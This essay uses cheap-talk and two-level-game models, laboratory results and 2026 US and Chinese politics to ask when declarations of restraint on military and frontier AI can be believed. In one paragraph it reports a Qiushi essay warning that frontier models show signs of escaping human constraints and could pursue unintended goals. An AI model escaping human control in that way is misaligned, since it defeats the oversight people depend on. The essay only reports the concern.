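# The multiple-audience problem when states declare restraint on military and frontier AI

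## Test whether two audiences can both believe one public statement

A declaration of restraint is a government's public statement that it will not develop, deploy or use some AI capability, or will do so only within stated limits. The government's rivals and allies hear it at the same time, as do its home audience (voters, legislators and the armed forces) and the companies that build the technology. The announcement is usually free to make, binds nobody and gives outsiders nothing to check, so it is what economists call cheap talk. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, point out that such talk can still help or hurt the speaker because listeners act on what they hear. They consider a claim credible if the speaker wants the listener to accept it when it is true and only then. A job applicant who would be miserable in a post beyond her ability will describe her ability honestly. But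 if she wants the better-paid post whatever her ability, the employer can't learn anything from her description.

A government that promises restraint to a rival alone wants the rival to hold back too, whether it means to keep the promise or cheat. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) proves that private, costless messages between adversaries carry no information when every kind of sender prefers more cooperation from the receiver, so a rational receiver ignores them. A second audience can change this, for better or worse, and the effect is simple enough to work out on paper before publishing a declaration.

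### The conditions for honesty

Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, built the simplest model in which the second listener matters. A sender knows which of two states of the world is true. For a declaration of restraint, the sender is a government that is sincere in state 1, where it will hold back, and insincere in state 2, where it will carry on whatever it says. The two listeners, a rival and an ally, know only the probability, π, that the government is sincere.

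After the sender speaks, each audience chooses between two actions. The rival can hold back or race. The ally can keep relying on the sender, or it can hedge by arming itself because it expects a partner that gives up a capability to protect it less well. This reaction is an assumption, and how real allies react is an empirical question. The rival earns x1 if it holds back when the sender is sincere, x2 if it races when the sender is insincere, and nothing if it guesses wrong. The ally's payoffs, y1 and y2, work the same way. All four numbers are positive, so both audiences want to know the truth. An audience that learns nothing acts on its prior belief π that the sender is sincere. For example, the rival then holds back only if πx1 is larger than (1 − π)x2.

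An audience matters to this problem only if what it believes could change what it does. A rival that will race regardless is therefore not an audience for a declaration of restraint in this sense, even if the sender addresses it directly.

The sender's payoff is the sum of what it gets from the two audiences. From the rival it gets v1 if it is sincere and the rival acts on that knowledge, and v2 if it is insincere and the rival acts on that. From the ally it gets w1 and w2 in the same two situations. Farrell and Gibbons set the payoff to zero wherever an audience acts on the wrong belief, so each number measures how much better or worse off the sender is when that audience knows the truth than when it believes the opposite. If a number is negative, the sender is tempted to lie to that audience, and the temptation is stronger the further the number is below zero.

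Now suppose that an audience takes the sender at its word, and ask whether the sender would abuse that trust. Alone with the rival, a sincere sender earns v1 by telling the truth and zero by lying, while an insincere sender earns v2 or zero. So the rival can safely trust a private statement only if

v1 ≥ 0 and v2 ≥ 0.

Alone with the ally, the conditions are w1 ≥ 0 and w2 ≥ 0. In public the sender has one message for everybody, so a lie misleads both audiences at once and earns zero from each. The truth earns the sum, and the conditions become

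v1 + w1 ≥ 0 and v2 + w2 ≥ 0.

If the conditions hold, there is a separating equilibrium, a stable outcome in which sincere and insincere senders say different things, so listeners can tell them apart. Otherwise, leaving aside strategies that involve deliberate randomness, the only equilibrium is a pooling one, in which both kinds of sender say the same thing and listeners learn nothing from it.

If honesty leaves a sender no worse off with each audience in private, it also leaves the sender no worse off in public, because the public payoff is the sum of the two private ones. A sender can also have reason to be honest in public when it has reason to lie to one audience in private, because a large gain with one audience can outweigh a small loss with the other. Farrell and Gibbons distinguish five cases on this basis. The payoffs below are illustrative, and the first audience is always the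 rival.

| Case | Second audience | v1, v2 | w1, w2 | Public sums | Who can believe a private claim | Can both believe a public claim? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full communication | Ally | 4, 2 | 1, 3 | 5, 5 | Both | Yes |
| One-sided discipline | Home audience | 3, 1 | −2, 1 | 1, 2 | Rival only | Yes |
| Mutual discipline | Ally | 4, −2 | −1, 3 | 3, 1 | Neither | Yes |
| Subversion | Home audience | 3, 1 | −4, 1 | −1, 2 | Rival only | No |
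| No communication | Ally | 4, −2 | −1, 1 | 3, −1 | Neither | No |

Under full communication, the sender has nothing to hide from anyone in either state, so it can say the same thing to any audience. Drafting mistakes happen in the other four cases.

### A declaration that works only in public

In the mutual-discipline row, a sincere sender gains 4 when the rival recognises its sincerity and holds back. An insincere sender loses 2 when the rival recognises its insincerity, because it wanted to race alone. With the ally, the incentives are reversed. A sincere sender loses 1 when the ally learns the truth and starts to arm itself, so it would rather quietly tell the ally that nothing has changed. An insincere sender gains 3 when the ally knows that the programme continues and keeps relying on it.

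In private, then, neither audience has any reason to believe the sender, because every sender, sincere or not, would tell the rival "we are holding back" and the ally "we are not". In public, the sender has to tell both the same thing. A sincere sender that declares restraint and is believed gains 4 from the rival's response and loses 1 from the ally's, for a total of 3, against zero if both think it insincere. An insincere sender that declines to declare restraint loses 2 with the rival and gains 3 with the ally, for a total of 1, against zero if it bluffs. Both types do better by telling the truth, so both audiences can believe the public statement. Farrell and Gibbons give the example of a firm that wants bond-raters to think it rich and its union to think it poor. It may be able to persuade both with a public statement, even though it couldn't persuade either in private.

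This works only for a fairly narrow range of payoffs. With the rival's numbers fixed at 4 and −2, w1 must be at least −4 and w2 at least 2. If the ally's rearmament lowered a sincere sender's payoff by 5 instead of 1, honesty would give it 4 − 5 = −1, so it would prefer to pass for insincere and would not declare. Silence would then stop being evidence of bad faith, since sincere governments would keep quiet too. If instead w1 stayed at −1 but the ally's reliance were worth only 1 to an insincere sender, not declaring would give it −2 + 1 = −1, so it would bluff. Every government would then declare restraint, and the declaration would not be evidence of sincerity.

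In words, a sincere sender must value the rival's restraint more than it fears the ally's hedging, and an insincere sender must value the ally's reliance more than the advantage of fooling the rival. People drafting a declaration in good faith can easily overlook the second condition, because they naturally think about their own government's payoffs. But the rival can't tell whether that government is sincere, so the rival's belief depends just as much on the payoffs an insincere government would face.

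Moderate alarm in the allied capital is part of what makes a public declaration of restraint credible to the rival. If guarantees and deployments reassure the ally so thoroughly that it would never hedge, whatever it believed about the declaration, then its reaction no longer gives the declaring state a reason to be truthful. The rival knows that the declaring state wants it to hold back whether or not that state is restraining itself, so the declaration becomes cheap talk that the rival has no reason to believe.

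### When a second audience spoils a credible message

Subversion is the opposite case, in which the rival would believe a private message but stops believing it once somebody else can hear. Let v1 = 3 and v2 = 1. A sincere sender wants the rival to know that it is holding back. An insincere sender also wants the rival to know the truth, perhaps because it is keeping the capability as a deterrent, which works only if the rival knows about it. Both kinds of sender therefore tell the truth in a private meeting.

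Adding a hawkish home audience, with w1 = −4 and w2 = 1, means that voters and legislators punish the government heavily if they learn that its restraint is real and reward it slightly if they learn that it is carrying on. In public, a sincere sender then earns 3 − 4 = −1 from honesty and zero from a denial. It therefore denies its restraint, and the rival learns nothing from the public statement either. Farrell and Gibbons relate this case to summit meetings, where heads of state might be left with posturing and no content if they had to make every negotiating statement in public.

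Whether both audiences can believe the public statement depends on the size of the domestic penalty. When the penalty is 4, neither audience should believe it. If the penalty falls to 2, the sincere sender earns 3 − 2 = 1 in public and speaks honestly, so both can believe it. This is one-sided discipline. The home audience, which could not have believed a private briefing, now learns the truth because the government cares more about convincing the rival than about misleading its own voters.

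Where the penalty stays high, Farrell and Gibbons expect the sender to use a private channel to tell the rival the truth, while telling the home audience nothing useful. If a private assurance leaks to the home audience with probability p, and voters who hear nothing assume there is no restraint, a sincere sender expects a payoff of 3 − 4p from telling the rival the truth and zero from lying. It therefore stays honest as long as p is no more than 3/4. A private promise can be believable even when it might leak, but the rival has to know roughly how likely a leak is.

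Choosing to give an assurance in private rather than in public can itself reveal information. Farrell and Gibbons left open what a listener should infer from hearing in private something the sender could have said in public. A rival that receives only private assurances might reasonably conclude that the sender's domestic position is weak, which affects how long the restraint will last.

Passing the test does not guarantee belief either. Farrell and Rabin stress that every cheap-talk game has an equilibrium in which listeners treat all talk as meaningless, even if honesty is also stable. But they think people who share a language start from the ordinary meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. Farrell and Gibbons suggest that a sender can answer a sceptical audience by pointing out that it gains from the claim if it is true and would lose from it if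 it were false. This argument is weaker when the sender gains by revealing nothing, which can happen when the two audiences would act on opposite beliefs if left uninformed.

### Degrees of restraint

Declarations are seldom all or nothing. A government may give up one use of a system and keep four others. Goltsman and Pavlov's *How to Talk to Multiple Audiences* (working paper 2008, journal article 2011) replaces the two states with a continuous scale from 0 to 1, which can stand for the degree of restraint. Each audience responds with an action on the same scale. The sender wants both actions to equal the true degree of restraint, θ. Each audience prefers θ + b, where b is its own bias and is known to everyone. In the version that is easiest to calculate, every degree of restraint is equally likely beforehand, and each player's loss grows with the square of the distance from its preferred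 action.

Suppose the ally has a bias of +0.3, meaning that at every level of restraint it hedges by 0.3 more than the sender would like. The rival has a bias of −0.2, meaning it reciprocates with 0.2 less restraint than the sender would like. The sender is therefore tempted to understate its restraint to the ally and overstate it to the rival.

A sender can be honest with a single biased listener only in coarse categories. If the listener accepted fine gradations, the sender would always exaggerate slightly. When the only choices are, say, "some restraint" and "near-total restraint", even the smallest exaggeration may be too large to benefit the sender. The bias must be smaller than 1/4 in absolute size to allow two distinguishable messages, smaller than 1/12 for three, and smaller than 1/24 for four.

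By that rule, the ally, at 0.3, can learn nothing in private. The rival, at 0.2, can distinguish two messages, but they cover unequal ranges of restraint. The boundary is at θ = 0.1, so the sender can credibly convey only whether its restraint is close to zero or greater than that.

Goltsman and Pavlov prove that a sender speaking in public behaves as though it faced one listener whose bias is the average of the two audiences' biases. Here that average is (0.3 − 0.2)/2 = 0.05, which is small enough for three messages, with boundaries at 0.533 and 0.867. Both audiences therefore learn whether restraint is below about half, between half and seven-eighths, or nearly complete. Measured by variance, private talk removes 27 per cent of the rival's uncertainty and none of the ally's, while the public statement removes 81 per cent for both. On a continuous scale, then, an audience that already trusts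 the sender can gain from the presence of another audience, which is impossible in the two-state model.

The result depends on the biases having opposite signs. If they are +0.3 and +0.2, the average is 0.25, the point at which even two distinct messages become impossible. The less biased audience would then learn nothing from a public statement, though it could have learned a little from a private one. With biases of +0.3 and −0.3, the average is zero and the sender can reveal the precise degree of restraint. This holds for any equal and opposite biases, however large, provided the sender cares about both audiences equally.

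If the sender does not care equally about its audiences, the simple average becomes a weighted one. The same formula covers more than two audiences. Adding a home audience that reacts to restraint by 0.3 more than the sender would like, with all three weighted equally, raises the average bias to 0.133. The number of messages then falls from three to two, with the boundary at 0.767. A government that could have distinguished "limited", "substantial" and "near-total" restraint when addressing only the rival and the ally can now credibly announce only whether its restraint is above or below roughly three-quarters.

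Governments also follow public declarations with private briefings, and Goltsman and Pavlov show that this combination can work better for the sender than either channel alone. In their example, one listener has no bias and the other has a bias of 1/4. The sender announces publicly whether the state of the world is above or below 0.732. If it is above, the sender then tells the unbiased listener the exact value in private. The sender's expected loss is 0.129, against 0.135 with the best purely public statement and 0.146 with purely private talk. The differences are modest, but foreign ministries would recognise the pattern of making a coarse public statement and giving the details to the partner whose interests are closest.

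### How people behave in the laboratory

All of this assumes that listeners work out the sender's incentives towards other listeners. Battaglini and Makarov (2010), in *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, tested whether they do. They recruited 48 Princeton students in four sessions of twelve. In each round a computer tossed a virtual coin and showed the result to a sender, who then sent the message "Heads" or "Tails", which could be true or false. Receivers saw only the message and chose between two actions. The students first played 18 rounds in pairs, to establish how they behaved in private. They then played 20 rounds in groups of three, with one sender and two receivers who saw the same message. Roles and groups changed at random every round, so nobody could build a reputation. The students earned between about $25 and $33.

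The three-person games reproduced the five cases, each played 64 times. The table gives the sender's gain in points from each receiver acting on the truth, then the share of messages that were truthful and the share of receivers who acted as if the message were true. Equilibrium predictions are in brackets. A figure of 50 per cent means the message carries no information.

| Case | Sender's gain from the truth (receiver 1, receiver 2) | Truthful messages | Receiver 1 believed | Receiver 2 believed |
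|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full communication | 10, 25 | 100% (100%) | 98% (100%) | 97% (100%) |
| One-sided discipline | 25, −15 | 92% (100%) | 97% (100%) | 17% (100%) |
| Mutual discipline | heads −10, 20; tails 20, −10 | 94% (100%) | 95% (100%) | 92% (100%) |
| Subversion | 10, −15 | 80% (50%) | 22% (50%) | 69% (50%) |
| No communication | −15, −20 | 56% (50%) | 55% (50%) | 70% (50%) |

Senders behaved much as Farrell and Gibbons would expect. In the mutual-discipline case, they told the truth 43 and 63 per cent of the time in the two private games, and 94 per cent of the time when they had to address both receivers at once. Battaglini and Makarov compared a private game with its public counterpart ten times, and the senders' behaviour fitted the prediction in all ten comparisons.

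The receivers got eight of the ten right. One of the misses was the one-sided-discipline game, in which receiver 2 has a direct conflict with the sender, but the sender has more to gain from being honest with receiver 1. Messages were true 92 per cent of the time, but receiver 2 believed them only 17 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent when the same conflict was played in private. Battaglini and Makarov's explanation is that these students considered their own conflict with the sender and ignored the other receiver. A rival government is quite likely to be in receiver 2's position, seeing the sender's strong reasons to deceive it but not considering what the sender would lose with its allies by lying. If so, the sender should explain that loss in the declaration or alongside it.

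The other prediction that the results did not fully support concerns mutual discipline. Belief rose for both receivers, but the increase was statistically significant for only one. Belief had little room to rise because receivers in the private versions of these games already believed 81 and 85 per cent of messages, far more than they should have. The experiment therefore gives strong evidence that a mixed audience makes senders honest, but rather weak evidence that listeners become more trusting as a result.

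Under subversion, the receiver whose interests matched the sender's was far too suspicious of public messages. This receiver believed 97 per cent of messages in private but only 22 per cent in public, although four out of five public messages were still true.

Mistakes became rarer with practice, and fastest for receivers whose own relationship with the sender suggested the opposite of what the whole game did. Students can learn over twenty rounds in an afternoon, but a government may make only one major declaration on a given capability in a decade, so there is less reason to expect its listeners to learn in time. A second experiment, reported in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Drugov, Hernán-González and colleagues, 2013), found that public communication disciplines senders, but much more weakly than in theory, and that subjects reasoned fewer steps ahead when they communicated in public.

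### Two audiences that spoil each other

In the two-state model, two audiences that would each believe the sender in private can always believe it together in public. *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences* (McLean 2008), a master's thesis at Central European University, showed that this is not always true with three states, because the sender can then be partly honest. It can reveal one state when that state is true and otherwise stay vague about which of the other two is true.

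Suppose a government, the sender, is about to stop work on a capability (state 1), limit it (state 2) or continue without limits (state 3). If the rival acts on the true state, the sender's payoff from the rival is 3 in state 1, 1 in state 2 and −4 in state 3. The corresponding payoffs from a hawkish home audience are −4, 1 and 3. As before, the sender gets zero from any audience that acts on the wrong state. Assume that each audience prepares for state 2 if it gets only a vague answer in private.

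If the government speaks only to the rival, it can credibly say "we are stopping" when it is, and otherwise stay vague. A government that is stopping gains 3 by saying so. One that is only limiting its work gets 1 from staying vague, because the rival then prepares for limits, and would get nothing by pretending to stop. One that is continuing without limits gets zero either way, so it has no reason to lie. For the same reason, a government that speaks only to the home audience can credibly say "we are continuing" when it is.

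In public the sums are −1 for a government that is stopping, 2 for one that is continuing within limits, and −1 for one that is continuing without limits. The first and last no longer want to announce the truth. Announcing limits also fails, even though both audiences can accept limits. Suppose the government announces limits whenever it has them. Silence then means that it is either stopping or continuing without limits, and a cautious rival that hears silence prepares for the worst. A government that is continuing without limits would be exposed to that rival, so it announces limits too, and the announcement loses its meaning. McLean calls this mutual subversion. Her example is an organiser who seeks money from two sponsors with fiercely opposed politics. He could tell each of them something true in private, but he ends up telling them nothing when they sit together.

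The warning sign in a declaration on AI is moderate wording that states at both extremes would adopt as cover. Whether they would do so depends on how each audience interprets the absence of an announcement. In this example, the moderate wording could stay honest if, hearing no announcement, the rival assumed the best and the home audience assumed that work was continuing.

### What the model leaves out

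Farrell and Gibbons leave out reputation. Suppose a government caught in a false statement loses 1 or more in later dealings. The bluffing sender in the earlier example would have lost 1 by being honest, so this penalty is enough to stop the bluff. The sincere sender that kept quiet for fear of its ally's rearmament would also have lost 1 by being honest. But it misled others by appearing less restrained than it was, and other states seem unlikely to punish a government for that. Concern for reputation should therefore work better against false declarations than against missing ones.

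The model also assumes that the audiences ignore each other, so the rival cares about the sender's intentions but not about what the ally does. This is a strange assumption for military competitors. If, in the mutual-discipline example, the ally's hedging provokes the rival to race after all with probability q, the sincere sender's gain from the rival falls from 4 to 4(1 − q). Its total payoff, 4(1 − q) − 1, turns negative once q exceeds three-quarters. A sincere sender can therefore still gain from the declaration when there is considerable friction between its listeners, but not when there is an outright arms race between them. Experimental evidence on such settings is thin. In *Cheap talk with multiple strategically interacting audiences*, Li and Peeters had a sender with a motive to understate demand address two firms that might both enter its market. The messages were more truthful than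 theory predicts and the receivers picked up on this, but efficient entry and payoffs did not rise above the study's benchmark.

Audiences may also decide something jointly, as when restraint takes effect only if enough other states sign up. *Going Public* (Du, Li and Xu, 2026) analyses a proposer who needs at least k of n members to accept. Private messages are useless to her because each member knows that, once she has decided to propose, she will send whatever message is most likely to win their acceptance. Public messages are never worse than private ones, and they are strictly better exactly when two members each share some interest with the proposer but conflict with one another. Subversion cannot arise under this acceptance rule. A government seeking signatures for a collective pledge therefore has a stronger case for speaking in public than one whose listeners will each decide separately.

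When three audiences act separately, the original conditions gain another term. Suppose an insincere sender gains 5 by fooling the rival but loses 3 with each of two allies if it does so. The loss with one ally is not enough to keep it honest (3 − 5 = −2), but the losses with both are (3 + 3 − 5 = 1). McLean calls this two-sided discipline. Leaving one government out of the audience can therefore make a declaration lose its credibility with another.

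The model's most serious limitation in practice is its assumption that everybody knows the sender's payoffs. No foreign ministry knows whether a rival government values its ally's reliance at 3 or at 1, and in the example an insincere sender declares restraint if the value is 1 but not if it is 3. Suppose the rival and the ally think the two values equally likely, and think beforehand that the sender is as likely to be sincere as not. All sincere senders declare, and so do the half of insincere senders with the lower value. A declaration then raises the probability of sincerity from one in two to two in three, provided both audiences still find that high enough to act on. The rival will find it high enough only if x2, its stake in racing against a cheat, is less than twice x1, its gain from holding back alongside an honest partner. If a government fears that wrongly trusting one promise would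 leave it permanently behind, x2 is far more than twice x1, and a two-in-three chance of sincerity will not persuade it to hold back.

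## Find out how much restraint the home audience will accept

In the two-audience model, the home audience is just another listener, and a sincere government can always do what it announces. Real governments depend on other people at home to carry out restraint. Legislators approve the funding and can order a programme to continue, officers write the doctrine, and a leader's own party can replace the leader. A government can therefore make a declaration sincerely and still fail to keep it. Before drafting one, it needs to estimate the most restraint these people would accept.

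### Two tables

Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, describes a leader negotiating at two tables at once. Foreign leaders sit at the first. Party and parliamentary figures, government agencies, interest groups and the leader's own advisers sit at the second, at home. Any provisional agreement reached abroad needs ratification, Putnam's term for any decision process at home, formal or informal, that an agreement must pass before it can take effect. The people at home can accept or reject the agreement, but if they change it, the foreign talks have to reopen. The win-set is the set of all agreements they would accept without changes, and two governments can reach a deal only where their win-sets overlap.

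A government may break a promise it could have kept (voluntary defection) or fail to keep one because people at home refuse (involuntary defection). The rival may be unable to tell which has happened, since a government that cheats has every reason to blame its legislature. At the Bonn economic summit of 1978, Jimmy Carter promised to end price controls on American oil, and the other governments worried about whether he could deliver. His negotiators had to convince them both that domestic politics limited what he could promise and that he could carry out what he did promise. Carter sent a senator to Bonn beforehand to help make the case.

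A declaration of restraint usually involves no treaty or vote, but it can still fail without consent at home, as Putnam's examples of informal ratification show. Labour unions can defeat an austerity programme by refusing to cooperate. An arms-for-hostages deal that the American and Iranian governments both seem to have favoured collapsed as soon as it became public. In 1930 the Japanese military had a special say over the London Naval Treaty, under the prevailing reading of the constitution. With AI, a legislature could fund a system that the president has promised to forgo, and a military service could keep it going by defining it as something the declaration doesn't cover.

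### What makes the home limit high or low

The win-set shrinks when people at home think they would lose little without a deal. People who expect their country to win an AI race think they would lose little by racing, while those who fear losing control of the technology think they could lose a lot. In classic arms control, most people at home want deep cuts by the rival and shallow cuts by their own side, and they differ mainly in how much they would risk to get them. In that setting, hard-line opposition only makes agreement harder.

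Restraint on AI divides people in more than one way, and these divisions can give a country's negotiators more options than they would have if people agreed. An example adapted from Putnam shows how. Suppose 45 per cent of a legislature would accept limits on autonomous weapons but would rather have no deal than limits on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Another 45 per cent feel the reverse, and the remaining 10 per cent prefer either kind of limit to no deal. Each kind of limit then has 55 per cent support against no deal, so the government can offer either. If instead 90 per cent would accept only the limits on weapons, the government could not offer limits on frontier AI.

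Institutions also affect how much restraint a leader can promise. Thirty-four of the hundred US senators can block a treaty, which is one reason a president might prefer a declaration. A leader whose party has strong discipline can expect support for a wider range of promises.

Leaders can also change how much restraint the home audience will accept. The Carter White House offered public works projects to wavering senators to get the Panama Canal Treaty ratified, and Putnam advises offering such favours to the undecided. But leaders often make restraint harder to accept at home. Rallying voters with talk of a missile gap makes a negotiator look firm abroad, and it can also harden domestic opinion so much that a later compromise fails. A government that has spent years describing AI as a race it must win will have the same trouble persuading voters to accept restraint.

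Foreign pressure sometimes raises the limit on what a home audience will accept. At the Bonn summit, the German chancellor Helmut Schmidt pretended to be reluctant to stimulate his economy, though he privately favoured it, and the deal let him overcome opponents he probably couldn't have beaten alone. Foreign demands worked because a powerful minority in each government already wanted the policy that other countries were demanding. A rival's offer to reciprocate could likewise strengthen the people at home who want AI limits for safety reasons, provided there are already enough of them.

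### The overlap on a scale

Let 0 stand for no restraint and 100 for a full halt to some kind of AI work. Suppose the rival will reciprocate only if the government promises at least 40, and the home audience will accept at most 55. The government wants to promise as little restraint as possible and the rival wants as much as it can get, so assume they settle on the midpoint, 47.5.

If the home audience will accept at most 45, the same split gives 42.5. The government gives up 5 points less because its own legislators are harder to please. If the home audience will accept at most 35, no promise can satisfy both sides.

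The improvement from 47.5 to 42.5 illustrates Schelling's conjecture. The strategist Thomas Schelling observed in 1960 that a negotiator often gains power from being visibly unable to concede. American negotiators used this on Panama, warning several times that any canal treaty would have to satisfy sixty-seven senators. Schelling also saw the danger that the other side might be unable to concede enough, as happens at 35. A government that plays up its critics at home therefore needs a good estimate of the least its rival will accept. The conjecture also assumes that a government wants to accept as little restraint as possible. If it wants limits for their own sake, perhaps because it fears accidents, a tight constraint at home only makes it worse off.

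All three results assume that everybody knows the home limit. *When and How Do Domestic Constraints Matter?* (Iida 1993) drops that assumption in a formal version of Putnam's game. If information is incomplete only between the two governments, a home constraint may or may not improve the bargain, but it doesn't make ratification difficult. If the uncertainty is about the home audience, ratification can fail, although a constrained negotiator may still do better on average than an unconstrained one. *Involuntary Defection in Two-Level Games* (Iida 1996) treats this uncertainty about home preferences as crucial to explaining why ratification fails.

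The scale shows how much damage it can do. Suppose that neither government knows the home limit, and every value from 35 to 55 is equally likely. The average is still 45. A promise of 42.5, which a known limit of 45 would have made safe, now has a 62.5 per cent chance of surviving at home, and a promise of 47.5 has a 37.5 per cent chance. Suppose also that a kept promise of r is worth r − 40 to the rival, and that the rival loses L if it holds back and the promise then fails. For promises between 35 and 55, its expected gain is

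(55 − r)/20 × (r − 40) − (r − 35)/20 × L.

When L is 5, this simplifies to −(r − 45)²/20, which is zero at a promise of 45 and negative everywhere else. If the rival stands to lose more than 5, no promise on the scale benefits the rival. If the limit had been known to be 45, there would have been a deal. The rival can avoid this problem by holding back only after the legislature acts, if it can tolerate the delay.

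Governments also have reasons to add to the uncertainty. Each gains by understating what its own people would accept, and each can seek a better offer by pretending to doubt the other's ability to deliver. Governments are poor at seeing through these tactics. Putnam reports that the negotiators at Bonn were usually wrong about one another's domestic politics.

A different problem arises when both leaders constrain themselves with public commitments. Suppose the government tells its voters that it will never go above 45, while the rival's leader promises his own voters that he won't hold back for less than 50. This turns an overlap of 15 points into a gap of 5. Bahar Leventoğlu and Ahmer Tarar showed in 2005 that when two negotiators would suffer similar political damage for backing down, both are tempted to make high public demands, and both end up worse off than if neither had. In *Public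 commitment in crisis bargaining* (2009), Tarar and Leventoğlu model states in a crisis and find that war becomes possible once both sides use public commitments for leverage, even if neither has private information. They see this as a reason to negotiate in secret.

Two sides can still reach a deal when both are constrained, and in Iida's model their bargains are fairly equal. The risk comes from leaders adding to the constraints they already have.

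### Who makes the promise

How much restraint voters accept seems to depend partly on who asks for it. *The Power of Compromise* (2020) challenges the common assumption that leaders who compromise lose their constituents' respect. In a series of survey experiments, *Hawks, Doves, and Peace* (Mattes and Weeks, 2019) found that hawks are better placed at home than doves to begin a reconciliation, which supports the old saying that only Nixon could go to China. The usual explanation is that a hawk who reaches out is acting against type, so voters infer that the policy is sound and that the leader is more moderate than they thought. On the scale, the same public might accept 55 from a hawk and 45 from a dove.

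This advantage does not extend abroad. Two later experiments, with 2,389 adults in April 2021 and 2,186 in May 2021, used a similar design but asked Americans to respond to a foreign leader's gesture. Participants read about a tense dispute with Russia in the Arctic in 2027, in which a fictional Russian leader announced that he was closing some of his military bases there. Half the participants read that he had a reputation for preferring military solutions, and the other half that he preferred diplomacy. They were asked whether the American president should close bases in return.

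| Stronger side in the Arctic beforehand | Russian bases closed | Americans in favour of closing US bases | Extra support if the Russian leader was a dove |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 of 7 | 37% | 16 points |
| United States | 5 of 7 | 45% | 12 points |
| Russia | 1 of 9 | 18% | 3 points |
| Russia | 7 of 9 | 44% | 6 points |

When one base closed, participants were 31 points more likely to believe that a dove wanted peace than that a hawk did, whichever side was stronger. Larger gestures raised support for reciprocating but did not significantly narrow the gap between hawks and doves. A hawk may therefore find it easier to win support for restraint at home but harder to convince the rival that it is sincere. A drafter choosing who should announce the restraint has to decide which audience is harder to persuade.

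Hawks may also choose not to use their advantage. If voters judge candidates by what they expect from them next, an electoral incentive can lead a hawk to reject a deal that would benefit both countries.

The bottom half of the table probably matters more for AI than the hawk-dove gap. When Russia was ahead and would have stayed ahead, fewer than one in five Americans wanted to reciprocate, and believing that the Russian leader was sincere made little difference. When Russia gave up enough bases to lose its lead, support more than doubled. These answers were about a hypothetical story, and a lead in AI is harder to measure than a lead in bases. Still, they suggest that voters care more about where restraint would leave their own country than about whether the other side means well.

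### The American limit in 2026

In a Gallup survey in spring 2025, 80 per cent of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development, while 9 per cent preferred speed. But people can favour domestic safety rules and still refuse a promise that might let China pull ahead. A government that wants to know how much restraint its public will accept should ask separately about slowing down alone and slowing down together with China, because the Arctic results suggest the answers could differ widely.

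Organised support for binding rules crosses the usual political lines. In September 2026, groups as different as Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies jointly asked the Senate to let the government, not AI companies, set mandatory safety standards.

According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), three serious bills on frontier AI were before Congress by early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system to evaluate advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

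- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start.
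- **The FRONTIER Act**, in Representative Lori Trahan's revised version, is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.

Of the three, the SAFE AI draft comes closest to what a declaration of restraint on frontier AI would need, because it would give the government legal power to slow development. None of them is law, so a president who promised such restraint today couldn't rely on them to enforce it.

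Bills are also a generous measure of what Congress would accept, since they reflect what their sponsors want. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by mid-September. How sponsors argue for their bills also matters. When Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the original FRONTIER Act in July, he said it would keep the United States the global leader in AI (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Legislators who support oversight that promises to preserve the American lead may not support a declaration that puts it at risk.

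Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 called for an AI-first force, with the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release. Any limit on military AI would need cooperation from the department carrying out this strategy. The home audience will therefore probably accept less restraint on military systems than on civilian frontier models, and a drafter should estimate the two separately.

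### Reading the Chinese limit from outside

Foreigners can't watch a ratification fight in Beijing as they can in Washington. Putnam expected leaders who are more independent of people at home to have larger win-sets, meaning a wider range of agreements they could get accepted at home. He also expected them to bargain from a weaker position, since an entrenched dictatorship is less believable than a democracy when it says domestic pressure prevents a concession. China's leaders still depend on party officials and the armed forces to carry out a policy, so what they tell those groups is evidence of which commitments they could keep.

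The Chinese political phrase *nei wai you bie* means that insiders and outsiders are to be treated differently. Officials give one account to the party and another to foreigners, so foreign analysts pay close attention to texts written mainly for party members, where there is less reason to flatter a foreign government.

Those texts changed during 2026. In June, Qiushi's *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026), a set of essays from the party journal *Hongqi Wengao*, included one that described AI as a tool of production with no consciousness. Its author worried that panic about machines replacing people could lead to strategic misjudgement, and wanted China to build AI that it controlled itself. In September, after a week of warnings from Silicon Valley about AI destroying humanity, China dismissed what it saw as fearmongering. Catherine Thorbecke described this in The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks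 different from China* (2026) and argued that Beijing had a more immediate fear of people using AI to tear society apart.

Two months later, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main theory journal, published a much starker essay, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*. In it, 青原 (2026) wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an intelligence explosion, AI could develop goals that differ from what people intended and might even threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The journal's website repeated the passage on 27 November in a shorter version, *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (Qiushi, 2026).

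The essay makes it safer for Chinese officials to argue for limits, because they can now cite the party's own journal. That is some evidence that the home audience will accept more restraint than before. But the essay does not commit China to any restraint. 青原 blames unnamed "individual countries" for export controls and exclusive clubs, and says their conduct has stalled cooperation on military AI. A companion text, Qiushi's *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026), calls for red lines and for keeping AI under human control, but proposes starting international cooperation with less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings and disaster relief. An official could agree with both texts and still oppose any limit on China's own programmes.

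The distinction between writing for insiders and writing for outsiders is also weaker than it used to be. Foreigners can read *Qiushi* online as soon as party members can, and its editors presumably know that. The more weight foreign governments give its essays because they are meant for insiders, the more reason the editors have to shape them with foreigners in mind.

### Does political risk at home persuade the rival?

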